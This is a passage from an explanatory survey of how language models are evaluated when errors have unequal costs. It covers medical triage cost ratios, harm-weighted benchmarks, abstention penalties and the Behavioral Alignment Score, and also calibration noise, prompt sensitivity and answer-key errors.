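Flores, Schiff and colleagues argue against a plain average of net benefit because it holds the value of a detected case constant while the threshold changes. Patients may agree about how bad an untreated cancer is but disagree about the side effects of treatment, in which case the value of treating a sick patient also varies. The researchers' own method also relies on an assumption, that the harm of leaving a sick patient untreated is constant. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) warns that the error costs built into either kind of average may not suit a given clinic, and suggests working them out from the clinical situation.

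### Costs hidden in language models' advice

A chatbot that tells people whether to go to an emergency department also trades missed emergencies against unnecessary visits, even if nobody has given it a cost ratio. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) worked out these ratios by asking each model, in separate queries, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for a recommendation. A model that recommends emergency care whenever its estimated probability is above one in eleven behaves as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

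Yamin and colleagues tested versions of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two DeepSeek V4 models on written cases from an earlier study of ChatGPT Health. In that study, the service recognised only 48% of emergencies and sent about 10% of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily. The four models in the main comparison ranked the cases well, with AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99. Yamin and colleagues therefore attribute much of the service's failure to how it implicitly weighed missed emergencies against unnecessary referrals. When they told GPT-5-mini, which reportedly ran the service, that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it recognised rose by roughly half, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.

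The service recognised fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's own probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate, so hidden priorities can't explain the whole failure. The 64 emergencies appear to be only four cases, each in 16 versions with different details, such as the patient's race and sex. On a broader set with 640 urgent cases, AUROC was 0.88 to 0.94.

When the models were given no instructions, the hidden ratio varied widely between them, and even between reasoning settings of the same model. Most models changed their recommendations in the right direction when given a ratio. GPT-5.4 followed it closely, while the two Claude models reacted too weakly, especially to extreme ratios. GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models hardly reacted when run with little or no reasoning.

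Older and smaller models did worse in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave two Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models the records of 768 women and asked whether each woman's risk of diabetes was high or low. Each prompt stated one of 11 cost ratios in one of three wordings. A model should answer "high" more often as the cost of a miss rises, and less often as the cost of a false alarm rises. Only two of the 12 combinations of model and wording showed both effects and also shifted steadily as the ratio changed. In most of the others, a larger number moved the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it described. The models' internal states still contained enough information to rank the women by risk about as well as standard statistical methods do, with an AUROC of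 about 0.83.

It is therefore safer to ask the model only for a probability and to apply the threshold outside it. Yamin and colleagues describe how a hospital could do this. Its clinicians choose a cost ratio and review a modest number of local cases, and a program finds the threshold that would have caused the least total harm in those cases. This threshold may differ from the theoretical one because most of the models they tested were poorly calibrated. For example, if the theoretical threshold is 10% but the model outputs 20% when the true risk is 10%, the program will find a threshold of about 20%. This method works as long as the model ranks patients well and its errors stay the same over time.

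### Benchmarks that weight errors by harm

Some recent medical benchmarks build the severity of errors into their scores. For *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) collected 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, and made ten variants of each. Specialists rated 4,249 possible actions for how much good or harm they would do. In a version of the paper with tests from mid-2026, following an AI system's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases across the 24 systems tested, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test, which a benchmark that counts only bad advice would miss.

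The overall NOHARM score gives more weight to severe errors than to moderate or mild ones. However, severity ratings don't show how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error, and a different ratio could change how systems that make different kinds of mistakes rank. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026) comes closer to the approach of Flores and colleagues. It tests whether language models can judge the urgency of cases in Nigerian primary care, and it scores them by expected cost, with different costs for different errors.

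Ratings by specialists are expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) replaces the doctors with a panel of language models, which can rate far more answers. But models differ widely in how they weigh a missed emergency against an unnecessary visit, so a panel's ratings of harm may also depend on which models are on it.

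## Scoring the choice between answering and abstaining

Whether a chatbot should answer or say "I don't know" depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, just as the decision to treat a patient depends on how bad each possible error would be. Most benchmarks don't account for this. They report accuracy, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

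*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of them correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer lost only a tenth of a point, GPT-5-mini would rank first.

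### A penalty stated in the question

The same researchers had proposed a remedy a year earlier. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggest adding a confidence threshold $t$ to each question, along with the scoring rule that makes it worth following. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

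$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

The expected score for answering is negative when $p$ is below $t$, zero when $p$ equals $t$, and positive when $p$ is above $t$, so answering is better than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above $t$. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at 0.75 as 2. A model that is 80% likely to be right gains an average of 0.2 points by answering at a threshold of 0.75, and loses an average of 1 point at 0.9. With $t = 0$ there is no penalty, and the score is ordinary accuracy.

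Indian entrance exams such as the JEE penalise wrong answers, and the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the test should state the penalty, and that popular benchmarks should adopt it instead of leaving it to specialised tests of false answers. If the penalty is hidden, models can't adapt to it, so a harsh penalty favours models that abstain often and a mild one favours models that rarely abstain. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

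In a February 2026 test of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, stating a penalty of 1 for wrong answers improved every model's penalised score. GPT-5 rose from 0.05 to 0.18, for example, and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22. But with stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment also shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject a useful fix. The researchers had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Without a stated penalty, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score under a penalty of 1 from 0.05 to 0.28.

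In other tests, models responded poorly to stated penalties. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), the models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty rose, as it should, because a penalty doesn't change the chance that an answer is right. But the models also kept answering, and their scores fell below zero on two sets of very hard questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes earlier work in which GPT-4o instead abstained too often, on 47% of questions at a threshold of only 10%. It also cites evidence that applying the threshold to a model's stated confidence afterwards gives better results than leaving the decision to the model.

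### Averaging over every threshold

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues introduced the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) in *BAS* (April 2026) to evaluate confidence scores used in this way. The model always answers and states a confidence $s$. An imaginary user with threshold $t$ accepts the answer if $s$ is at least $t$ and otherwise ignores it, and the rule above gives the points. BAS is the average number of points over users whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1.

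Only users with thresholds up to $s$ accept the answer. If it is right, each of them gains 1 point, so the average is

$$\int_0^s 1\,dt = s.$$

If it is wrong, each of them loses $t/(1-t)$, which is the same as $1/(1-t) - 1$. The average is then

$$-\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}\,dt = \int_0^s\left(1-\frac{1}{1-t}\right)dt = s+\ln(1-s).$$

A model's BAS is the mean of these values over all its answers. The maximum is 1 and there is no minimum. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0, which amounts to always abstaining, scores 0.

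Suppose a model gives ten answers, nine of them right, and states the same confidence each time.

| Stated confidence | Each right answer | The wrong answer | BAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | −0.19 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | −1.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | −3.62 | 0.53 |
| 0.9999 | 1.00 | −8.21 | 0.08 |

The honest report of 0.9 has the highest expected value. This holds in general, because an answer with probability $p$ of being right and stated confidence $s$ has expected value $s + (1-p)\ln(1-s)$, which is highest at $s = p$. BAS is therefore a strictly proper scoring rule. It also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence of the same size. In this example, stating 0.99 instead of 0.9 lowers the expected value by 0.14, while stating 0.81 lowers it by only 0.03.

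### The costs that BAS assumes

Schervish's result implies that BAS differs from the Brier score and log loss only in how it weights each threshold. In BAS, a right answer is worth 1 to every user, while the penalty for a wrong one grows with the user's threshold $t$. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) expresses the same rule as losses relative to a perfect score. The loss is 1 for an abstention and $1/(1-t)$ for an error, which is 10 when $t = 0.9$. Averaging evenly over users therefore gives the most influence to users with the highest thresholds.

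*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) multiplies every reward and penalty by $1-t$, so that a right answer scores $1-t$ and a wrong one scores $-t$. This doesn't change the best choice for any single user, because the expected score for answering is still positive in exactly the same cases. But an even average over users now gives $s - s^2/2$ for a right answer and $-s^2/2$ for a wrong one. These values are half the outcome (1 or 0) minus half the squared error, so for a fixed set of answers they rank confidence scores exactly as the Brier score does. BAS and the Brier score start from the same choice between answering and abstaining, but scale each user's results differently before averaging them.

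| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Brier weight: 1 | Log loss weight: 1/(t(1−t)) | BAS weight: 1/(1−t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 | 11.1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 1 | 11.1 | 10 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 101 | 100 |

BAS gives thresholds between 99% and 99.9% as much total weight as all thresholds from 0 to 90%. That may suit a system that recommends drug doses, but it doesn't suit a tool that suggests titles for a half-remembered book, where a wrong suggestion wastes a few seconds and a reasonable user would look at any title with a 20% chance of being right.

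Log loss penalises wrong answers given with nearly 100% confidence as severely as BAS does, but it also heavily penalises low confidence in right answers. Under log loss, a right answer given with 1% confidence receives the same penalty as a wrong one given with 99%. Under BAS, the first scores 0.01 out of a possible 1 and the second scores −3.6. Wu and colleagues use this difference to construct two models with the same log loss and Brier score but BAS values of 0.22 and −0.46. They describe BAS as the only measure in their comparison that is derived from decisions, but this overlooks Schervish's result.

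Whether a score should penalize low confidence in a right answer so lightly depends on what happens when the system abstains. If the user can ask a colleague, little is lost. In an emergency, abstaining can do more harm than a wrong answer, and most of the severe errors in the NOHARM tests were omissions. BAS gives every abstention a value of zero, so it can't account for this difference in harm.

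An evaluator can replace the even spread of users with a custom weight $w(t)$. A right answer then earns $\int_0^s w(t)\,dt$ and a wrong one loses $\int_0^s \frac{t}{1-t}w(t)\,dt$. Wu and colleagues scored DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Grok-3 with $w = 2t$ and $w = 3t^2$, which put even more weight on high thresholds. The models' ranking on each test did not change, although GPT-4o's score on mathematics problems fell from −5.06 to −13.61.

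Limiting the range of thresholds would often be more useful. Suppose a company knows that its users' thresholds lie between 50% and 90%, and gives every threshold in that range equal weight. A right answer stated at 90% or more then earns 1 and a wrong one loses 3.02. In the example of ten answers, stating 0.9 and stating 0.99 both give 0.60, because no user would act differently. The drawback is that other reports can now score as well as the true confidence.

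A limited range also solves the problem of wrong answers stated at exactly 100% confidence. As with log loss, a single one would otherwise give a model an infinitely bad score. Wu and colleagues therefore lower any confidence above 0.9999 to that value, which makes the worst possible loss about 8.2 points. It would have been 12.8 if they had chosen 0.999999. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it matters a great deal for models that often report 100% confidence.

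### Twelve models on three tests

Wu and colleagues asked 12 models to give short answers to questions, each with a probability that the answer was right. They used SimpleQA, multiple-choice medical questions from MedQA, and the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions. Newer models have since replaced most of the 12.

| Model | SimpleQA, right | BAS | MedQA, right | BAS | AIME, right | BAS |
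|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% | −0.48 | 92.1% | 0.76 | 66.7% | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17.6% | −0.63 | 91.8% | 0.76 | 65.0% | 0.24 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 12.0% | −0.66 | 91.0% | 0.74 | 75.0% | 0.57 |
| Grok-3 Mini | 19.6% | −0.86 | 86.9% | 0.68 | 85.0% | 0.48 |
| Grok-3 | 32.9% | −0.90 | 91.0% | 0.73 | 55.0% | 0.21 |
| Mistral Large | 28.7% | −1.09 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 43.3% | −0.31 |
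| Mistral Medium | 20.2% | −1.26 | 84.8% | 0.57 | 30.0% | −1.42 |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% | −1.30 | 91.3% | 0.70 | 11.7% | −5.06 |
| Mistral Small | 10.9% | −1.63 | 80.0% | 0.47 | 5.0% | −1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.4% | −2.97 | 84.0% | 0.57 | 8.3% | −3.81 |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% | −3.63 | 80.8% | 0.39 | 15.0% | −6.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.9% | −3.86 | 79.8% | 0.48 | 11.7% | −5.01 |

On SimpleQA, every model scored worse than it would have by abstaining on every question. Grok-3 was the most accurate, but GPT-oss had a better BAS with barely a third as many correct answers. The paper gives two values for GPT-4o on SimpleQA, −1.30 and −1.11, and doesn't explain the difference.

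GPT-4o and GPT-oss had similar scores on MedQA, but on AIME GPT-4o scored −5.06 and GPT-oss scored 0.57. GPT-4o solved only seven of the 60 AIME problems. A wrong answer stated at 99% confidence loses 3.6 points, so 53 such answers could not have brought the average down to −5.06. At least 25 of GPT-4o's wrong answers must have had a stated confidence above 99%.

BAS also depends directly on accuracy. A right answer can earn at most 1 and a wrong one at most 0, so no model's BAS can exceed its accuracy. This limit partly explains why larger and more accurate models tend to have a higher BAS. A fairer check compares each model with the constant baseline used earlier for ConfidenceBench, which always states the model's own accuracy as its confidence. For a model with accuracy $a$, this baseline earns $a + (1-a)\ln(1-a)$. GPT-oss beat its baseline on AIME (0.57 against 0.40), so its confidence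 scores carried useful information. Phi-4 scored below its baseline on MedQA (0.39 against 0.49).

Expected calibration error (ECE) can miss differences in how often a model gives wrong answers with near-100% confidence. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were about equally accurate, with ECEs of 0.681 and 0.688 and AURCs of 0.75 and 0.74. Their BAS values were −2.97 and −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. Raising the confidence of a wrong answer from 90% to 100% lowers that answer's score by 6.8 points. Doing this to a quarter of all answers would account for the whole BAS gap but change ECE by only about 0.025. On AIME, the two models again had similar ECEs (0.528 and 0.548) and very different BAS values, but there Mistral's confidence scores also ranked its answers better.

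Log loss would have exposed the same mistakes. Across all the models and tests, Wu and colleagues found that BAS and log loss were highly correlated, because confident errors dominate both. The main practical advantage of BAS is its meaningful zero point. If the score is negative, a user with no particular threshold in mind would have done better to ignore the model.

### Asking for three answers, and recalibrating

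Wu and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence scores of five models on SimpleQA. In top-k elicitation, the model lists its $k$ most likely answers (here $k = 3$) with probabilities that sum to 1, and the evaluator uses the first-ranked answer. In self-reflection, the model answers, then rates its answer in a second step. The last column shows the result of isotonic regression fitted on 1,000 other questions.

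| Model | Direct question | Self-reflection | Top three answers | Top three, then self-reflection | Direct question, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss 120B | −0.66 | −0.61 | −0.22 | −0.31 | 0.000 |
| Grok-3 Mini | −0.86 | −0.92 | −0.50 | −0.58 | 0.026 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.97 | −2.05 | −0.25 | −0.54 | 0.024 |
| Phi-4 | −3.63 | −3.60 | −0.61 | −2.23 | 0.004 |
| GPT-4o mini | −3.86 | −0.94 | −0.42 | −0.91 | 0.001 |

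The prompt that asks for three answers needs only one query and scored best of the four for every model, although every score was still below zero. Accuracy and AURC hardly changed, so the gain came from lower confidence, not better ranking. Confidence probably fell because a model that has to divide 100% among three answers can't easily give all of it to the first.

Recalibration did more, cutting ECE from between 0.61 and 0.89 to 0.06 or less and bringing every BAS to about zero or slightly above. But these models were right on only 9% to 20% of the questions, and using each model's overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have given a BAS of between about 0.004 and 0.02. The recalibrated scores did roughly as well as that constant. They no longer misled users, but they gave little help in finding the few right answers.

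It also took few examples. For GPT-oss, 50 labelled answers worked as well as 1,000, while ten left BAS at −0.07. But nearly all of GPT-oss's answers deserved low confidence, which is an easy pattern to learn. A model with a more varied record might need many more examples.

### A leaderboard that subtracts wrong answers

The net score on AA-Omniscience, the factual test described earlier, is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the rule of Kalai and colleagues with a threshold of 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, cites their argument that most benchmarks reward guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 at the launch in November 2025. In a later Artificial Analysis ranking, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but came third on the net score with 20, behind Gemini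 3.1 Pro Preview with 33 and Claude Opus 4.7 with 26.

The current version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore got about 12% of the questions wrong and left about 9% unanswered or only partly answered.

A user with a stricter threshold of 90%, at which each wrong answer loses 9 points, would rank the models differently. Fable 5.2 would score about −29. Gemini 4 Carbon, which answers wrongly on only about 4% of the questions it doesn't get right, would score at least 24, given the accuracy of at least 45% that Voss reported. These figures assume the models' answers would stay the same, but Fable 5.2 might decline more often if the prompt stated the harsher penalty.

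The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, doesn't use the net score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the hallucination rate, subtracted from 1, a weight of 5%. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model didn't answer correctly, so replacing an abstention with a right answer raises the rate. For a model with high accuracy, this can outweigh the gain in accuracy. If Fable 5.2 correctly answered another 1% of the questions, all previously declined, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80% and its hallucination rate from about 57% to 60%. The first change would add 0.10 points to the index and the second would subtract about 0.14, so the model's score would fall by about 0.04 points.

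## Whether a benchmark gives the same verdict when its procedure changes

A benchmark result depends on the model and on how many questions the testers ask, how they word the prompt and how they mark the answers. If a small change in the procedure reverses the ranking of two models, the original ranking was weak evidence about the models.

### Calibration error from chance alone

A perfectly calibrated model should have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, but on a finite test it almost never does. Suppose such a model gives 200 answers, 40 at each of five confidence levels: 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 95%. On average, 30 of the 40 answers at 75% will be right, but one test may find 27 and another 34. The observed accuracy at this level has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.25/40} = 0.068$, and the average gap, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 times that, or 0.055. A positive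 gap at one level doesn't cancel a negative one at another, because ECE uses absolute values. With $n_m$ answers at confidence $p_m$ and $N$ answers in total, the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sum_m \frac{n_m}{N}\sqrt{\frac{p_m(1-p_m)}{n_m}}.$$

For these 200 answers it comes to 0.050, and a single test would usually give a value between 0.02 and 0.08.

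The error grows with the square root of the number of bins and shrinks with the square root of the number of answers. The table gives the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 50% and 100%.

| Equal-width bins from 0 to 100% | 200 answers | 1,000 answers | 5,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.022 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.070 | 0.031 | 0.014 |
| 50 | 0.11 | 0.050 | 0.022 |

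Using fewer bins reduces this noise, but opposite errors within a wide bin can cancel out, so no number of bins is right for every test.

The bias mainly affects well-calibrated models. If a model is overconfident by 20 points at every confidence level, chance makes some gaps larger and others smaller, and ECE stays close to 0.20. On ConfidenceBench, which has 200 questions, the lowest ECE was the human volunteer's 0.053. A perfectly calibrated person could easily get that score by chance.

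A tester can check whether a model's ECE is higher than chance would explain by simulating a calibrated model. The tester keeps the model's real confidence scores, randomly marks each answer right or wrong, using its confidence score as the probability that it is right, and computes ECE. The tester repeats this a thousand times and compares the real ECE with the simulated values.

Another remedy is to subtract the noise. In 2019, Ananya Kumar, Percy Liang and Tengyu Ma proposed doing this for the squared gap in each bin:

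$$(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m-1}.$$

If 27 of the 40 answers given 75% confidence are right, the squared gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.0056. The noise term is also 0.0056, so subtracting it leaves no measured miscalibration.

Some measures avoid bins. One sorts the answers by confidence, keeps a running total of outcome minus confidence, and divides the largest absolute total by the number of answers. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins but not the effect of chance, so the calibrated model with 200 answers would still score about 0.035.

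Bootstrap intervals show how much a result could vary with the choice of questions. The tester draws 200 answers at random from the original 200, with repeats allowed, recomputes the measure, and does this thousands of times. Each redraw adds noise to that already in the original sample, which biases ECE upward. The redrawn values for the calibrated model would centre on about 0.07 instead of 0.05, and the interval would almost never reach zero. Bootstrapping works better for the difference between two models on the same questions, where much of the bias cancels. If a model answers each question several times, the tester should redraw whole questions, because answers to the same question tend to share mistakes.

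### The same answers after different prompts

Larger samples don't help if the procedure changes the result. For *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Hankyeol Kim and Pilsung Kang collected answers from five small open models, including Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5 9B, to questions from four datasets, with 734 to 1,155 answers for each of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. They kept each answer, its verbalised confidence and the verdict on it fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability.

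That text matters because a chat model may answer "What is the capital of Australia?" with a full sentence. It then assigns a low probability to the bare word "Canberra", even though its full sentence would be correct. Instructing the model to reply with only a short guess makes the bare word much more likely.

| Score, averaged over the 20 combinations | Mean score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
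| Token probability after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |
| Verbalised confidence (unchanged) | | 0.433 | 0.702 |

Average ECE was the same in both contexts, although token probability was underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the full prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and verbalised confidence had the better average AUROC in one comparison but the worse in the other. Counting only reversals that the 95% intervals supported, the better method changed in eight combinations by ECE and in eight by AUROC.

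Most of the change in ranking came from the instruction to give a short guess, while the request for a probability made almost no difference. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that already asked for a short guess, switching to the full prompt never produced a clear reversal. The bare question is therefore a poor baseline for a chat model, and the largest shifts overstate how much two careful testers would disagree. But published practice does vary. Of the 15 methods used in 12 earlier studies, nine took the score from a prompt that didn't ask for confidence and six from one that did. The descriptions of four methods didn't state the exact context.

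The problem mostly affects free-text answers. When the models chose a letter from a list, ECE shifted by 0.057 or less for four of the five. The number of bins mattered far less than the prompt. The number of reversals stayed at eight when ECE was calculated with anywhere from 5 to 50 bins.

If a hospital or school recalibrates a model under one prompt, rewriting the prompt can undo the benefit. Applying an isotonic correction fitted on one context to the other gave a Brier score 0.12 to 0.15 higher than a correction fitted on the right context.

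Verbalised confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang supplied an answer and asked the model only for the probability that it was right. On trivia questions whose answers have several accepted spellings, the model gave the standard form 11 points more confidence than the first listed alternative. Across all four datasets, it gave a right answer in its standard form only about 6 points more than a plausible wrong answer from another model. On the trivia questions, it gave right answers in the alternative spelling 2 points less than the wrong ones.

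### Rewording and changed meaning

A good confidence score should ignore changes in wording but respond to changes in meaning. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, tested ten methods on 11 models, including versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and GPT-4o, with three measures:

- Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores when the instruction has ten different wordings and the answer keeps its meaning.
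- Stability is the same calculation for repeated answers to one prompt that all mean the same thing.
- Sensitivity is how much more the scores differ between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning.

None of these needs an answer key, although the researchers relied on GPT-4o to decide which answers meant the same.

A simulation shows why they wanted the third measure. They simulated a score that equals a model's chance of getting a question right, regardless of which answer it gives. The score had an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83, which most real methods would not match, but its sensitivity was zero. If a model sometimes answers "Canberra" and sometimes "Sydney" to the same question, the score gives both answers the same confidence.

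The table shows five of the ten methods on PopQA, a set of factual questions. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Probe after the answer | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
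| Probe before the answer | 0.08 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

The probe that reads only the question did almost as well as the imaginary score. It had the lowest ECE of these five, although it gives right and wrong answers to the same question the same score.

High robustness is weak evidence that a confidence score is useful, since a constant score would get 1.00. The rewordings were mild, for example "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and all of them asked for a brief reply. That explains why token probability was robust here but changed so much in the tests by Kim and Kang, where most of the change came from whether the prompt asked for a short answer.

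Sensitivity rewards any difference in confidence between two answers, even if the wrong answer gets the higher score, or if both are wrong and may deserve the same low score. It is therefore a useful addition to AUROC but can't replace it.

### Errors in the answer key

Errors in the answer key can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of right answers, perhaps because they use an unusual spelling, and never accepts a wrong one. Answers that are right 95% of the time would be marked right only $0.95 \times 0.95 = 90.25\%$ of the time. For the perfectly calibrated model with five confidence levels, ECE would approach 0.0375 rather than zero as the number of questions grew.

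The distortion is worst for strong models. If answers stated at 99% are right 99% of the time, the key will mark 5.95% of them wrong instead of 1%, so confident errors will look about six times as common as they are. Recalibrating a model on this key would worsen its calibration by teaching it to state 94% for answers that are right 99% of the time.

Graders can also accept wrong answers. If a grader rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones, a true accuracy of $p$ becomes

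$$p' = (1-a)p + b(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{p'-b}{1-a-b}.$$

If a grader rejects 5% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, a calibrated model looks overconfident above 50% and underconfident below it, as if its scores were too extreme. A tester who knows both error rates can correct for them, provided they are the same at every confidence level. Checking only the rejected answers finds the correct ones that were rejected but misses the wrong ones that were accepted. Human graders who disagree cause similar problems.

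Even a deliberate choice of marking rule can change a comparison. Kim and Kang normally marked an answer correct if it contained a listed answer or was contained in one. When they required an exact match on three of the datasets, average accuracy fell from 49% to 39%. The lower accuracy was closer to the token probabilities after the bare question, which were underconfident, and further from the verbalised scores, which were overconfident. The difference between the two ECEs therefore moved by 0.18 in favour of token probability, although no answer or score had changed.

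Excluding replies that a program can't read is another hidden way of selecting which answers are scored. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), a study of African languages, found that excluding these replies reversed which of two prompts looked more accurate on one test. When Kim and Kang asked for confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, only 26% of Llama 3's replies included the required label.

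### Repairing scores and auditing what remains

Even when the answer key is right and the model is calibrated, the model's mistakes may follow a pattern. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time, but whose errors all come from confusing minutes with hours. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, yet anyone who knows the pattern can predict every mistake.

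They split the Brier score into three parts. With $s$ for the stated score and $q(s)$ for the true accuracy of answers with that score,

$$\text{Brier} = \text{noise} + \text{hidden differences} + \operatorname{mean}\,(s - q(s))^2.$$

The last part is Murphy's reliability term, the only one that recalibration can remove. If the model had stated 90% confidence throughout, its Brier score would be 0.17. Correcting the confidence to 80% lowers the Brier score to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 comes entirely from differences between the two kinds of question, which a constant confidence score cannot reflect.

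Their method, RADAR, has three steps: repair, adoption and audit. The repair needs no labelled answers from the new setting. A probe learns to predict correctness from labelled answers in the old setting, then makes predictions for unlabelled questions from the new one. Isotonic regression maps the original score to those predictions. The probe can be wrong about individual answers as long as its errors cancel among answers with the same score. In a controlled test of three equally inaccurate artificial probes, the two whose errors cancelled produced nearly perfect repairs. The third was always 8 points too high, and the repaired scores had the same error.

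Dey and colleagues tested the repair on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B under three kinds of shift: to harder mathematics, to another mathematics collection and to another subject. Its mean squared error was 4.9% to 16.4% lower than that of isotonic regression on the old labels. For Llama, when the subject shifted from general knowledge and history to science, the error was 0.325 without correction, 0.099 with isotonic regression on the old labels and 0.083 with the repair. Using the probe's own predictions as the confidence score gave an error of 0.054, and did better than the repair in all six cases. The repair is therefore mainly useful where a system can pass on only the original score. It gave no advantage when the same problems appeared with new names, reordered facts or irrelevant details.

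The adoption step tests whether a repair is good enough to use. It tracks the fortune of an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit and bets, on each labelled question from the new setting, that the repaired score has the smaller squared error. If the repair doesn't help, the gambler has no expected gain, so a large fortune is strong evidence that the repair helps. With five candidate repairs and a 5% limit on false adoptions, the fortune has to reach $5/0.05 = 100$. In 47,400 replays on stored answers, this betting test adopted a better score 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older test with the same guarantee. But 99% of the scores the betting test adopted were direct predictions from richer information, not repaired versions of the original score.

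The audit looks for patterns in the remaining errors. It takes $r$, the outcome minus the confidence score, for pairs of answers to different questions, and averages

$$r_i\, r_j\, k(i,j),$$

where $k$ is larger for more similar answers. In the example, each confusion of minutes and hours has $r = -0.8$, so pairs of such answers push the average above zero even though $r$ averages zero overall. In seven of eight controlled tests without any real pattern, the false-alarm rate was between 4.9% and 5.9%, close to the intended 5%, and in the eighth it was 6.3%. The audit can find only patterns in the features the tester chose, so a pass doesn't prove that none remain.

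Lower error did not always lead to better decisions. On harder mathematics problems, one system accepted answers with a score of at least 0.90 and sent the rest to a person. Refitting the repair for Qwen lowered the highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the system went from accepting 73% of answers to accepting none. RADAR can't correct errors in the answer key, because it treats the labels as correct. A grader that rejects 5% of right answers would distort the results of all three steps.

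### Ability, difficulty or consistency

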